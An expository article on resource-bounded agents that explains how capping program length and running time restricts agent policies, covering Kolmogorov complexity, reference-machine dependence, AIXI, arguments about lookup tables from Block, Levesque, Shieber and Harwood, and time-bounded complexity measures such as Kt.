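# Resource-bounded agents: limiting agent programs by description length and running time

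## What does it mean to limit an agent by the length of its program?

A resource-bounded agent has limited computing resources for choosing its actions. Economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence long worked instead with the perfectly rational agent, which at every moment takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. No such agent exists outside trivial settings because, as Russell and Subramanian explain in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, choosing an action takes computation, and computation takes time.

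One way to limit an agent is to require that it be a program, and to limit the program's length in bits, the number of steps it may run before each action, or both. We can then study mathematically how well the best program within those limits performs, and how far it falls short of the ideal agent without limits. A length limit is easier to state than a time limit, but it is odder because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it.

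### Policies, programs and scores

An agent interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. In chess, an action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward stays at 0 until the game ends. The history is the full record of past actions, observations and rewards. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines a policy as a function that maps each history to the next action.

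A policy specifies which action the agent takes after each history, but not how the agent computes it. An agent program is a finite string of bits that carries out a policy when run on a specified machine. Two chess programs that make the same move in every position share a policy, even if one searches ahead and the other looks up each move in a stored table, and their lengths may differ enormously. Length is therefore a property of programs, and a policy has a length only in the derived sense that some shortest program carries it out. Most policies have no program, because there are only countably many finite strings but uncountably many functions from histories to actions.

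To compare agents one needs a score. In a single known environment the usual score is expected total reward, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. A designer seldom knows the environment, so the score becomes an average over a set of environments $E$, each with a probability $P(E)$:

$$V(p) = \sum_{E} P(E)\, V(p, E)$$

Here $V(p,E)$ is what program $p$ earns in environment $E$. Russell and Subramanian let the designer supply the set of environments and their probabilities, and they replace rewards with a utility function on the whole sequence of states. That function defines the designer's problem, but the program need not represent it. Universal artificial intelligence, a theory founded by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, instead includes every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still measures intelligence this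 way.

### Short programs and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of a program is the number of bits it has on a stated reference machine. The machine must be universal, meaning that it can run the programs of any other machine once it has a suitable interpreter. Counting the programs of at most $l$ bits is easy. There is one string with no bits, there are two with one bit, four with two bits, and so on:

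$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^l = 2^{l+1} - 1$$

There are fewer than $2^{l+1}$ binary strings of at most $l$ bits, and some of them will not be valid programs for the machine. The class of allowed programs is therefore finite, whereas it would be infinite without the length limit.

A cap of $l$ bits leaves finitely many programs, so at least one of them has the highest score, though it may be impossible to find. An infinite class may have no best member, because scores can approach a bound that no member reaches. Leike and Hutter prove that, under the universal measure, computable policies come arbitrarily close to the highest possible score but none attains it.

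A cap on program length leaves a finite number of programs, but that number can be huge. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory holds $2^{26}$ bits, which allows $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. The cap is still severe relative to the number of policies. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and receives one yes-or-no observation per cycle, ignoring rewards. Over ten cycles it can face $1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 512 = 1023$ different situations, so it has $2^{1023}$ possible policies. Fewer than $2^{101}$ programs have 100 bits or less, so at most one policy in $2^{922}$ can be implemented within that limit.

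The standard tool for studying which policies fit within a length limit is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and halts, however long it takes. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a row of 10,000 ones. A program for it needs little more than the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits, and an instruction to print. Most strings can't be shortened much. By the same count as above, fewer than one string in $2^k$ has a description more than $k$ bits shorter than itself, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Regular strings are the exception, and the same holds for policies, so a cap at $l$ bits admits only those regular enough for a program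 of that size to produce.

No program can compute $K$. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, proves this with a formal version of Berry's paradox, in which a short phrase names the smallest number that no short phrase can name. Suppose some program did compute $K$. A second program could then take a number $m$, go through all strings in turn, and output the first whose complexity exceeds $m$. This program and $m$ together describe the output in about $c + \log_2 m$ bits, where $c$ is a constant and $\log_2 m$ is roughly the number of bits needed to write $m$. But the output has no description of $m$ bits or fewer, which is a contradiction when $m$ is large enough to exceed the length of this description.

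One can still approximate $K(x)$ from above by running all candidate programs in parallel for longer and longer, lowering the estimate whenever a shorter one prints $x$. The estimate eventually reaches $K(x)$, but the procedure doesn't show when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print $x$. Stopping every program after a stated number of steps gives a computable substitute, time-bounded complexity. For agents, it is easy to check that a given program has at most $l$ bits, but no general method can take a longer program and an arbitrary $l$ and decide whether some program of at most $l$ bits carries out the same policy.

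### The choice of reference machine

All of these lengths are relative to a machine. The invariance theorem limits the damage. If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the complexities on two universal machines, there is a constant $C$ such that for every string $x$

$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C$$

The constant depends on the two machines and not on $x$. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this with programming languages. Putting a Java compiler written in Lisp in front of the shortest Java program that prints $x$ gives a Lisp program that prints $x$. The Lisp program is longer than the Java program by the length of the compiler, which is the same for every $x$. Swapping the languages gives the other half of the inequality.

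A constant doesn't matter in a theorem about ever longer strings, but it can make a limit of $l = 1{,}000$ bits useless. If the translator between two machines takes 5,000 bits, the theorem allows a policy's shortest program to be 300 bits long on one machine and 5,300 on the other, so the limit would admit the policy on only one of them. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes that in practice the constant "c can be arbitrarily large", and the effect is greatest for short strings. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a machine designed so that a row of zeros is more complex than any other string of its length.

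Saying that a policy has a short program is meaningless unless we specify the machine that runs it, because any computable policy, however elaborate, has a one-bit program on some universal machine. Such a machine reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 1, it carries out the chosen policy. If the bit is 0, it passes the remaining bits to an ordinary universal machine. The new machine is therefore also universal, and each of the ordinary machine's programs is only one bit longer on it.

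The obvious reply is to specify the machine. For an agent that will run on a particular computer, the machine is already given, and Russell and Subramanian include it in their definition of the best program. Pure theory gives no such basis for choosing a machine. Leike and Hutter recount Markus Müller's attempt to find one in 2010. Müller used the lengths of compilers to set the probability that one universal machine simulates another, then looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists.

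Another reply is to let $l$ grow and prove only what holds in the limit, where any constant becomes negligible. Grünwald and Vitányi accept this for the whole field, calling the theory "inherently asymptotic" and a single statement such as $K(a) = b$ "not very meaningful". But such a result gives no information about any particular cap. A more modest reply is to compare lengths only up to a constant. If the translator takes 5,000 bits, a gap of a million bits between two policies is meaningful but a gap of 40 bits is not. This seems the right approach when the gaps are large, but it doesn't help when they are small.

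### AIXI, and two uses of description length

The ideal against which this literature measures limited agents is Hutter's AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line. In cycle $k$ of a life of $m$ cycles, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-|q|}$$

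The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal machine, and $q$ is a program for an environment that takes the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. The innermost sum collects every $q$ that reproduces the history so far and continues it in one particular way. Each $q$ has a weight of $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs must mark their own end so that no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1. The square bracket contains the future reward in that continuation. The alternating sums and maxima cover the remaining cycles in order, averaging over what the environment may return and picking the best action at each of the agent's turns. The agent needs no separate learning mechanism, because a program $q$ drops out of the sum as soon as the history contradicts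 it.

Suppose, for example, that one cycle remains and only two environment programs, one of 10 bits and one of 13, still agree with the history. The 10-bit program has 8 times the weight of the other. Under the 10-bit program, the left action gives a reward of 1 and the right action gives 0; under the 13-bit program, left gives 0 and right gives 5. The expected reward is 8/9 for left and 5/9 for right, so AIXI chooses left. It would choose right only if the reward for right under the 13-bit program were more than 8. No computer can carry out the full calculation, because it covers all programs, including those that never halt.

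The problem with reference machines is acute for AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) described AIXI's dependence on the machine as slight, but in 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI's behaviour has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. They take any computable policy and shift most of the weight onto an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. An AIXI with these weights never deviates as long as the policy's expected reward (on a scale from 0 to 1) stays above a small threshold $\varepsilon$. It therefore never gathers evidence against the penalty, because only a deviation would test it.

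The machine behind these weights is close to an ordinary one. With $\varepsilon$ at one thousandth, it can run every ordinary program with at most ten extra bits. A translator in the other direction has to include a description of the favoured policy, so requiring short translators both ways would rule out machines that favour elaborate policies, but not one that favours "do nothing", which has a very short description. Measuring the translators' lengths also requires a trusted machine, which would still have to be chosen.

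A cap of $l$ bits on agent programs restricts which policies the agent can follow, without assuming anything about the environment. AIXI's formula has no such cap. The length in the formula is the length of a program for the environment, and the maxima range over every action in every history, hence over all policies, including those that no program can compute.

These two uses of description length are independent, though readers often confuse them. AIXI weights environments by description length but places no limit on the agent. Russell and Subramanian restrict the agent to programs that a given machine can run, but allow any probability distribution over environments. AIXItl, the computable agent that Hutter derives from AIXI, does both. It compares agent programs of at most $l$ bits and $t$ steps per action by their expected reward under the simplicity weighting.

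The justifications also differ. Theorists give simpler environments more weight on the view, known as Occam's razor, that simpler worlds are more likely. They cap the length of agent programs because memory is limited or because they want to study small programs. Even in a simple world, an agent may need a long program to act well. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that plays well at tournament speed may need a large store of openings and endgames.

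*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI by applying the simplicity weight to whole "universes", each of which describes the agent's own behaviour together with its surroundings. Universes with several similar agents have shorter descriptions, because the description includes the shared part only once, and so they receive more weight. Length therefore affects what the agent believes about itself, but the agent's program is no more limited than in AIXI.

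### Cap, weight and price

There are several ways to limit an agent program $p$ by its length. A hard cap allows only programs with $|p| \le l$ and treats them all equally. A weighting allows every program but favours short ones, typically by a factor of $2^{-|p|}$, the probability of producing $p$ by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A program 20 bits longer than another then starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. A penalty subtracts $c$ from the score $V(p)$ for each bit, and the program with the highest $V(p) - c\,|p|$ is chosen.

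The most familiar penalties are on running time. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good, whom Russell and Subramanian cite, spoke of maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian model an agent that loses $c$ units of utility for every second it thinks. Its best program is the single decision procedure with the greatest quality minus $c$ times its running time. If the agent instead has a fixed deadline, its best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time.

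A deadline and a penalty on running time can favor different procedures, as they do for three that Russell and Subramanian use as an illustration. The procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds respectively. Under a six-second deadline, the middle procedure is best. If a fixed penalty per second is subtracted from quality instead, the middle procedure is never the sole winner. The slowest is best when the penalty is below 0.1 per second, the quickest is best when it is above 0.1, and all three tie at zero when it is exactly 0.1.

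A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount $c$ from a program's score for each bit of its length. The program with the highest score after the penalty also has the highest original score among all programs no longer than itself, because any program that was no longer and scored higher would still be ahead after the penalty. The converse is false, so a cap on length can select programs that would not be best under any penalty. A penalty also implies a cap if the original scores lie between 0 and 1, since a program more than $1/c$ bits longer than the shortest one then loses too much to be best.

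Changing the machine affects length caps, length penalties and length-based weights differently. If the change added the same number of bits to every program, penalties and relative weights would rank programs as before, and only the cap would become stricter. The invariance theorem bounds the change for each string by a constant, but it doesn't guarantee that the change is uniform. Within that bound, one program may get shorter while another gets longer, so their relative weights can shift by a factor exponential in the constant.

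### Computable and feasible policies

None of these limits on length restricts running time. A policy is computable if some program eventually outputs the right action for each history. Russell and Subramanian call a policy feasible on a machine $M$ if some program on $M$ outputs each action at the moment it is due. Far fewer policies are feasible than computable. In chess, for example, a program that searches every line of play to the end would find a perfect move in any position, so perfect play is computable. On a personal computer under tournament rules, the same program would run out of time while still calculating, so its actual policy on that machine is to take no action. A limit on length does not exclude this program, because exhaustive search takes only a few lines of code.

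## Can a length limit rule out a lookup table?

Exhaustive search is a short program that takes far too long to run, while a lookup table answers at once but may need an enormous program. A lookup table for chess would list every position with a move beside it. The program would only find the current position and play the stored move, without ever comparing moves.

A table can copy any finite stretch of behaviour. If an agent has taken thirty actions, another program can store and replay them, and a longer table can copy a longer record. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether a program works out its actions or looks them up. Knowing the program's length can help, because a table grows with the number of inputs it covers, whereas a program that computes a function stays the same length however many inputs we try. Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*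 asks when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, and for this reason suggests a cap on description length to filter out tables.

### The size of a full table

Replaying one record takes little memory, but it reproduces only what the agent did on one occasion. To reproduce what the agent would have done under any sequence of observations, the table needs an entry for every sequence. Suppose the agent receives one of two observations before each action and then chooses between two actions. It may have seen two different sequences by its first action, four by its second, and so on. Over 30 steps the number of entries is

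$$2 + 4 + 8 + \cdots + 2^{30} = 2^{31} - 2$$

The table needs no separate entries for different past actions, because its earlier entries determine those actions. Each entry is one bit, so the table takes about 268 megabytes. For 60 steps it takes $2^{61} - 2$ bits, or about 288 petabytes. With 1,024 possible observations instead of two, the table has over a billion entries by the third step.

A program limited to one million bits can hold a full lookup table for 18 steps (524,286 bits) but not for 19 (1,048,574 bits). A shorter program may still carry out the same policy as a table that doesn't fit. For example, the 30-step table for an agent that always takes the first action contains two billion identical bits, but a very short program can produce the same actions. Most tables can't be shortened much, though, so a limit that excludes a table usually excludes its policy too.

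### A lower bound on the length of a table

In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood (2025) worked out how many correct answers a program of known length must give before we can be sure that it isn't a lookup table. The program maps strings to strings, and its answers so far agree with some function $f$. Harwood counts it as a lookup table if it stores a representation of each input-output pair and searches this list for the input it receives. The simplest table stores every string in full, which takes 200 billion bits for a hundred inputs and a hundred outputs of a billion bits each.

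A table can save space by storing short codewords in place of the strings, along with a fixed routine that translates between them. Harwood still calls this a table, since one can point to a row and name the input and output it stands for. The codewords can't be arbitrarily short, however. They lie end to end in the program's memory, and the program has to recover each one without extra marks between them. Codes that permit this are uniquely decodable. If the distinct codewords have lengths $\ell_1, \ell_2, \ldots$, they must satisfy the Kraft-McMillan inequality:

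$$\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i} \le 1$$

The codewords 0, 10 and 11 use the whole allowance, since $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 1$. Adding a fourth requires lengthening at least one of them.

Suppose the table has $N$ entries in all, counting inputs and outputs, and the $i$-th distinct string fills $c_i$ of them. The total length to minimise is $\sum_i c_i \ell_i$. The shortest code uses the whole allowance, so the inequality becomes an equation, and the method of Lagrange multipliers then makes $2^{-\ell_i}$ proportional to $c_i$. The terms $2^{-\ell_i}$ add up to 1 and the counts $c_i$ add up to $N$, so $2^{-\ell_i} = c_i/N$. The best lengths are therefore $\ell_i = \log_2(N/c_i)$, and the shortest possible table has length

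$$L_{\min} = \sum_i c_i \log_2 \frac{N}{c_i} = N H$$

Here $H$ is the Shannon entropy of the entries, the average number of bits needed to identify an entry picked at random. Common strings get shorter codewords than rare ones. The formula allows fractional codeword lengths, so a real table can only be longer.

A lookup table needs more bits to store varied answers, so questions with varied answers rule it out sooner. For example, four inputs with four different outputs make eight distinct entries of 3 bits each, or 24 bits. If all four inputs share one output, that output needs only a 1-bit codeword, and the total falls to 16 bits.

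When $n$ inputs have $n$ different outputs and no string is both an input and an output, every entry occurs once and the bound is $2n \log_2 (2n)$ bits. Harwood's example is a function that adds a thousand zeros to the end of its input. The tester avoids inputs that already end in a thousand zeros, so that no string appears twice. If the program is one million bits long, the bound exceeds its length once $n$ reaches about 31,400. A program of that size that has answered 31,400 such questions correctly is not a table in Harwood's sense.

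The bound is often very loose because it leaves out the search routine and the translator. For the hundred pairs of billion-bit strings, it gives only $200 \log_2 200$, or about 1,529 bits. But a translator that turned 8-bit codewords into irregular billion-bit outputs would have to contain those outputs.

Harwood's count holds even if the programmer knew every question in advance. A tester who picks questions at random after the program is finished needs far fewer. If the inputs are 100-bit strings, a million-bit table has fewer than a million rows and covers less than one in $10^{24}$ of them. A single correct answer is then strong evidence against a table, provided the answer is too long to guess.

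### Tables that escape the bound

Harwood's formula includes space for the inputs, but a table can often omit them. The 268-megabyte table above stores no observation sequences, because the program reads each sequence as a binary number and looks up the answer at that position. This works whenever the inputs fill a whole range, such as all strings of 20 bits. For a yes-or-no function on those strings that gives each answer half the time, Harwood's formula allots 23 bits to each input, or about 24 million bits in total, but a list of the answers takes only about one million. With $n$ different outputs and no stored inputs, the bound falls to $n \log_2 n$, and it takes about 62,700 correct answers to rule out a table in a million-bit program, twice as many as before.

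A program can also avoid storing scattered inputs if it first applies a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any string into a row number. A commenter under Harwood's post suggested this and a simpler method, which divides the input by the number of rows and uses the remainder as the row number. Such a program returns some stored output for every input, and many inputs share a row. The commenter proposed counting distinct outputs instead of inputs. Harwood agreed that only this count could exclude a table from every part of a program. He explained that the post had assumed a table would give an error, or at least a wrong answer, for any input it didn't hold. A yes-or-no function has only two outputs, so no number of correct answers about it can exclude a small table somewhere inside the program.

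Programs that mix calculation with tables are a harder case. For example, a program can compute the function $f$ that squares the last digit of a whole number by calculating the last digit and then looking up its square in a table of ten rows. Harwood counts this program as computing $f$ for every whole number, because no row is specific to one input and the first step captures something true about $f$. On this view, a table is still a table if the inputs are first recoded reversibly, but a step that merges many inputs into one counts as computation. Harwood calls the criterion "slightly arbitrary", but it does at least track the saving in length, since merging lets ten rows serve infinitely many inputs.

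Another commenter described a program that can check whether $y$ is the right answer to $x$ but can find $y$ only by trying every candidate in turn. This program stores no answers and may be very short, so it can meet a length limit however slow it is.

Harwood's bound therefore excludes only a program of at most $l$ bits that stores a codeword for every tested input and another for its output. Passing the test doesn't show that the program computes $f$ either, because it may compute another function that agrees with $f$ on the tested inputs.

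One reader doubted that the distinction matters, since computing a function is just a very good way to compress its table. Harwood replied that two programs can agree on every tested input and differ on the rest. A pure table with fewer rows than there are possible inputs must fail on some of them, while a program that computes $f$ will not. The reader answered that which algorithm a program uses almost always matters more than whether it uses a table, and that nearly all real programs use both. Harwood did not dispute this. Excluding tables is a weak result about structure, and the post presents it as one.

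### Conversation and addition by table

Philosophers have argued about lookup tables since shortly after Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that a machine with a complete dictionary of responses could pass without doing anything we would ordinarily call thinking.

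Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described this machine in detail. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. Block imagines programmers recording all those in which one party replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. A smaller version stores a tree with one sensible reply to each thing the judge might say at each point, so an opening shared by several conversations is stored only once. Block concludes that the machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types, but "has the intelligence of a toaster". If so, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

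The obvious objection to a lookup table is its size. Block supposes, admittedly without evidence, that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test uses a hundred of them, which gives $10^{1500}$ conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows the judge up to 500 characters per turn, using mostly words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and finds about $3 \times 10^{367}$ possible inputs for a single turn. A tree for fifty exchanges then has more than $10^{17,000}$ nodes.

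Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because one conceivable counterexample refutes a claim about what intelligence is. Block also suggests that the machine might be feasible with a smaller vocabulary, or with a few trees and some programming tricks. McDermott objects that the tricks change the machine. If the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name, a pure table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. A program that stores the name in a variable can use one branch for all of them, but it is then doing a little computation. McDermott argues that cutting the tree down to a feasible size would take serious research on language and knowledge, and the result would no longer be a trivial program. This seems right, and Harwood makes the same point about the last-digit program.

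Conversation is a poor test case because nobody can write out the program that a table would have to replace. Hector Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) uses addition instead. It argues against John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book. Levesque's man can't add, and people hand him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. He uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until he reaches the printed sum. He isn't adding, but Book A would need $10^{200}$ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque puts at about $10^{100}$ (the usual estimate is nearer $10^{80}$). Sorting each list first would cut the number of entries by a factor of about $2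 \times 10^{18}$, leaving about $4 \times 10^{181}$. A partial book with $10^{20}$ entries would have an answer for only one random list in $10^{180}$.

Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four short procedures. The first procedure looks up two digits in the table, the second uses the first to add a digit to a three-digit number, the third adds up a column of twenty digits, and the fourth works through the columns from right to left, carrying between them. Someone who learns Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

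Levesque also considers a mixed case, Book C, which relies on a device that stores the sums of all $10^{20}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, about the limit of what anyone could build in 2009. The man uses the device repeatedly to work through his list. Levesque counts this as addition in base $10^{10}$, with an unusually large table of single-digit sums. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, and the man read the answer off the device in one step, Levesque would say that the man can't add. The difference is that Book C, unlike one-step lookup, extends easily to longer lists of longer numbers.

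Levesque infers from this that nobody could fake Chinese conversation either, since it is far more complex than adding twenty numbers. The argument against a complete table also applies to Chinese, but the step from "not a table" to "understands Chinese" is weaker. Levesque counts any general procedure that takes the numbers apart and recombines them as adding, however bizarre it is, so ruling out the table leaves little besides procedures that add. We have no comparable account of what counts as understanding a language.

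### How long a conversation can a table sustain?

Stuart Shieber turned the size objection into a time limit. A table that covers every conversation of a given length needs storage exponential in that length, so the longest conversation it can cover grows only with the logarithm of its memory. If the memory holds $M$ bits and conversation carries $\beta$ bits of information per second, the limit is roughly

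$$T = \frac{\log_2 M}{\beta}$$

English carries about five bits per word, and people speak about 200 words a minute, so $\beta$ is about 17 bits per second. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) imagined a memory the size of the universe, with one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physics recognises, and rounded its capacity up to $10^{200}$ bits. A lookup table of that size covers about 670 characters, or less than a minute of talk. Even $10^{1200}$ bits would cover only about 800 words.

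*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) refines the estimate of how long a lookup table could keep passing a Turing test. A memory the size of the universe could hold enough for a 36.6-second test, but signals from most of it would not arrive before the test ended. Allowing for the speed of light reduces the limit to about 27 seconds, which no longer depends on the age of the universe. Some work in quantum gravity suggests that a region's storage capacity depends on its surface area instead of its volume, which would lower the limit to about 18 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds. Each further second multiplies the required memory by about 100,000.

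These calculations assume that the machine can handle every conversation, but a judge sees only a few. Shieber addresses this with random sampling. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in less than half of all possible tests. The chance that it responds sensibly in more than three quarters of $k$ randomly chosen tests is below $e^{-k/16}$, which is about one in 500 for a hundred tests and one in $10^{27}$ for a thousand. A machine that does this well can therefore almost certainly respond sensibly in at least half of all possible tests, and a lookup table that could do so would not fit in the universe. The size of the universe in effect sets the limit $l$, so nobody has to open the machine to measure its program.

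Shieber concludes that the memorising machine is no objection to the Turing test. His conclusion holds if the test is meant as evidence about machines that could exist, but it doesn't refute Block's claim about the concept of intelligence, and in 2007 Shieber granted that the machine is conceivable. He did reject Block's suggestion that infinitely divisible matter could store an unlimited table in a space the size of a head, because the storage limit based on surface area applies however finely matter divides.

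Block had already considered adding a size condition to the definition of intelligence, so that sensible responses count only if the system avoids an exponential explosion. Block objects that this gives up behaviourism, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. The same is true of any limit on program length, and Harwood accepts that the bound combines an observation about behaviour with an assumption about structure. Block also objects that the condition is ambiguous. A clever table might qualify if a system need only postpone the explosion long enough to pass the test, but human beings might not qualify if a system must avoid the explosion altogether. Shieber's figures largely remove the first worry for pure tables, since these can't postpone the explosion for even a minute.

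Some philosophers doubt Block's reason for calling the table unintelligent, and some doubt that it is unintelligent at all. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends behaviourism by arguing that the table's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, rather than its inner workings. McDermott imagines mechanically converting a program that models a human mind into a table of everything it would say, so that nobody has to think up the replies in advance. McDermott argues that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit to the original program. If McDermott is right, a length limit separates two programs with the same policy, but not necessarily a mind from a mindless machine.

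A generous enough length limit would allow Block's last example, a computer that stores the position, velocity and charge of every particle in a person's body and calculates what the person would type. The program would be immensely long, but it would be the same length whether the conversation lasted an hour or a decade. Block thought that this computer arguably wasn't intelligent, though according to Shieber he has since said that this goes too far.

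## Why limit running time as well as length?

A length limit that allows Block's particle-by-particle simulation does not restrict how long each reply takes. Far shorter programs can also take too long to reply. Exhaustive search in chess, for example, tries each legal move, calls itself on the resulting position, and picks the move with the best guaranteed outcome. If every position has 30 legal moves and a game lasts 80 moves, counting both sides, the search has to examine $30^{80}$ lines of play, or about $10^{118}$. A computer that examined $10^{18}$ of them per second would need about $10^{100}$ seconds, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old.

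A length limit can therefore admit this program while excluding a table of chess positions that would answer at once. A time limit alone has the opposite effect, because a machine that can jump straight to any memory address can look up one of $2^{60}$ rows in roughly 60 steps, one for each bit of the row number. A designer has to limit both length and running time to get programs that could actually run.

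### Finding the best short program

Limiting time also helps us find the highest-scoring program of at most $l$ bits. If we run all the candidates without a time limit to compare them, some will still be running no matter when we stop, and no general method can tell which of those would eventually finish (the halting problem).

To tell whether a program of at most $n$ bits will halt, it would be enough to know how long to wait. The longest running time of any halting program of at most $n$ bits is the Busy Beaver function, $BB(n)$. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) recall in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* that this function grows faster than any computable function. No computer can therefore work out a safe waiting time for every $n$.

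No method can find the best program of at most $l$ bits in every case, as a simple game shows. The agent names a whole number $N$ and earns a reward of $N/(N+1)$, so larger numbers always earn more. A program that never answers earns nothing. The best program of at most $l$ bits is therefore the one that names the largest number. Suppose some method could find it for every $l$. We could then write a new program that applies the method to $l$, runs the program it finds, and adds one to the result. The new program needs a fixed number of bits for these instructions and about $2\log_2 l$ bits to record $l$, which total less than $l$ when $l$ is large. It would then be within the limit but name a larger number than the best program, which is a contradiction. Someone might still identify the best program for one small $l$.

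A limit of $t$ steps per action removes this obstacle. There are fewer than $2^{l+1}$ programs within the length limit, so we can run each one, count any that overruns as having failed, and compare the scores, provided that we can compute them. The best program is therefore computable, but finding it this way is far out of practical reach, since with $l = 100$ there are up to $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ programs to try.

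A running-time limit has to count every step, because, as Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind points out, a program can run forever within a finite limit that counts only certain operations. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) also describes a way to find the best short routine without a fixed time limit. It needs a finite set of tasks whose answers a program can check, and which can eventually be solved by trying every possible answer in turn. Sunehag pairs each candidate routine with this exhaustive search and alternates their steps. The system returns the routine's answer if it is correct, and the exhaustive search still finishes if the routine gives a wrong answer or runs forever. Every run therefore ends, so we can add up the steps each candidate needs and pick the one with the lowest total.

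This doesn't conflict with the number-naming game, because no test in that game can recognise the best possible answer. The method also works with a length penalty instead of a cap. If exhaustive search takes a million steps and each bit of a routine adds a penalty of 100 steps, no routine longer than 10,000 bits can beat exhaustive search, so longer routines don't need to be checked. But the selected routine is only the best on the tasks used to select it, and may save no steps on others.

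### Time-bounded complexity and Kt

Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity ignores time. Time-bounded complexity counts only programs that finish within $t$ steps:

$$K^t(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) \text{ outputs } x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\}$$

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity as the best compression achievable when decompression must finish in a set time. According to *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020), Kolmogorov's founding paper already proposed studying how the necessary length of a program depends on its "permissible difficulty".

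Suppose that a string of 1,000 bits has three programs worth considering:

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log₂(steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints a stored copy | 1,020 | $2^{10}$ | 1,030 |
| Calculates the string | 200 | $2^{30}$ | 230 |
| Calculates it by a slower method | 190 | $2^{70}$ | 260 |

The string's Kolmogorov complexity is 190 bits. With a limit of a million steps, its time-bounded complexity is 1,020 bits, because only the program that stores a copy of the string finishes in time. The time-bounded complexity falls to 200 bits when the limit $t$ reaches $2^{30}$, about a billion steps, and to 190 bits when $t$ reaches $2^{70}$.

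We can compute the time-bounded complexity of $x$ by running every program no longer than the one that prints a stored copy of $x$, stopping each after $t$ steps, and taking the length of the shortest one that produced $x$. As $t$ grows, the result falls until it reaches $K(x)$, but no computable function of $x$ gives how large $t$ must be. If one did, we could run all the programs for that long and compute $K(x)$, which is uncomputable. A time limit therefore gives a computable upper bound on $K$, and *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) adds that we can match any computable upper bound on $K$ by choosing a suitable time limit.

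Running time depends on the machine even more than length does. Moving to another universal machine changes a program's length by at most a constant but can change its running time by a polynomial. Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe* gives the example of a machine that needs $t^2 + 4t + 23$ steps to simulate $t$ steps of another. A limit of 1,000 steps on the simulated machine then corresponds to 1,004,023 steps on the machine simulating it.

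Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, combines length and time in one number instead of fixing a limit. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives it as

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p,\,t}\{|p| + \lceil \log_2 t \rceil : U(p) \text{ outputs } x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\}$$

Each doubling of the running time adds as much to the total as one extra bit of length. In the table, the 200-bit program has the lowest total, so Kt is 230. The 190-bit program is ten bits shorter but takes $2^{40}$ times as long, which adds 40 to its total. Even so, a very slow program can have the lowest total if it is short enough. A 50-bit program that took $2^{100}$ steps would bring Kt down to 150, though no computer could finish running it.

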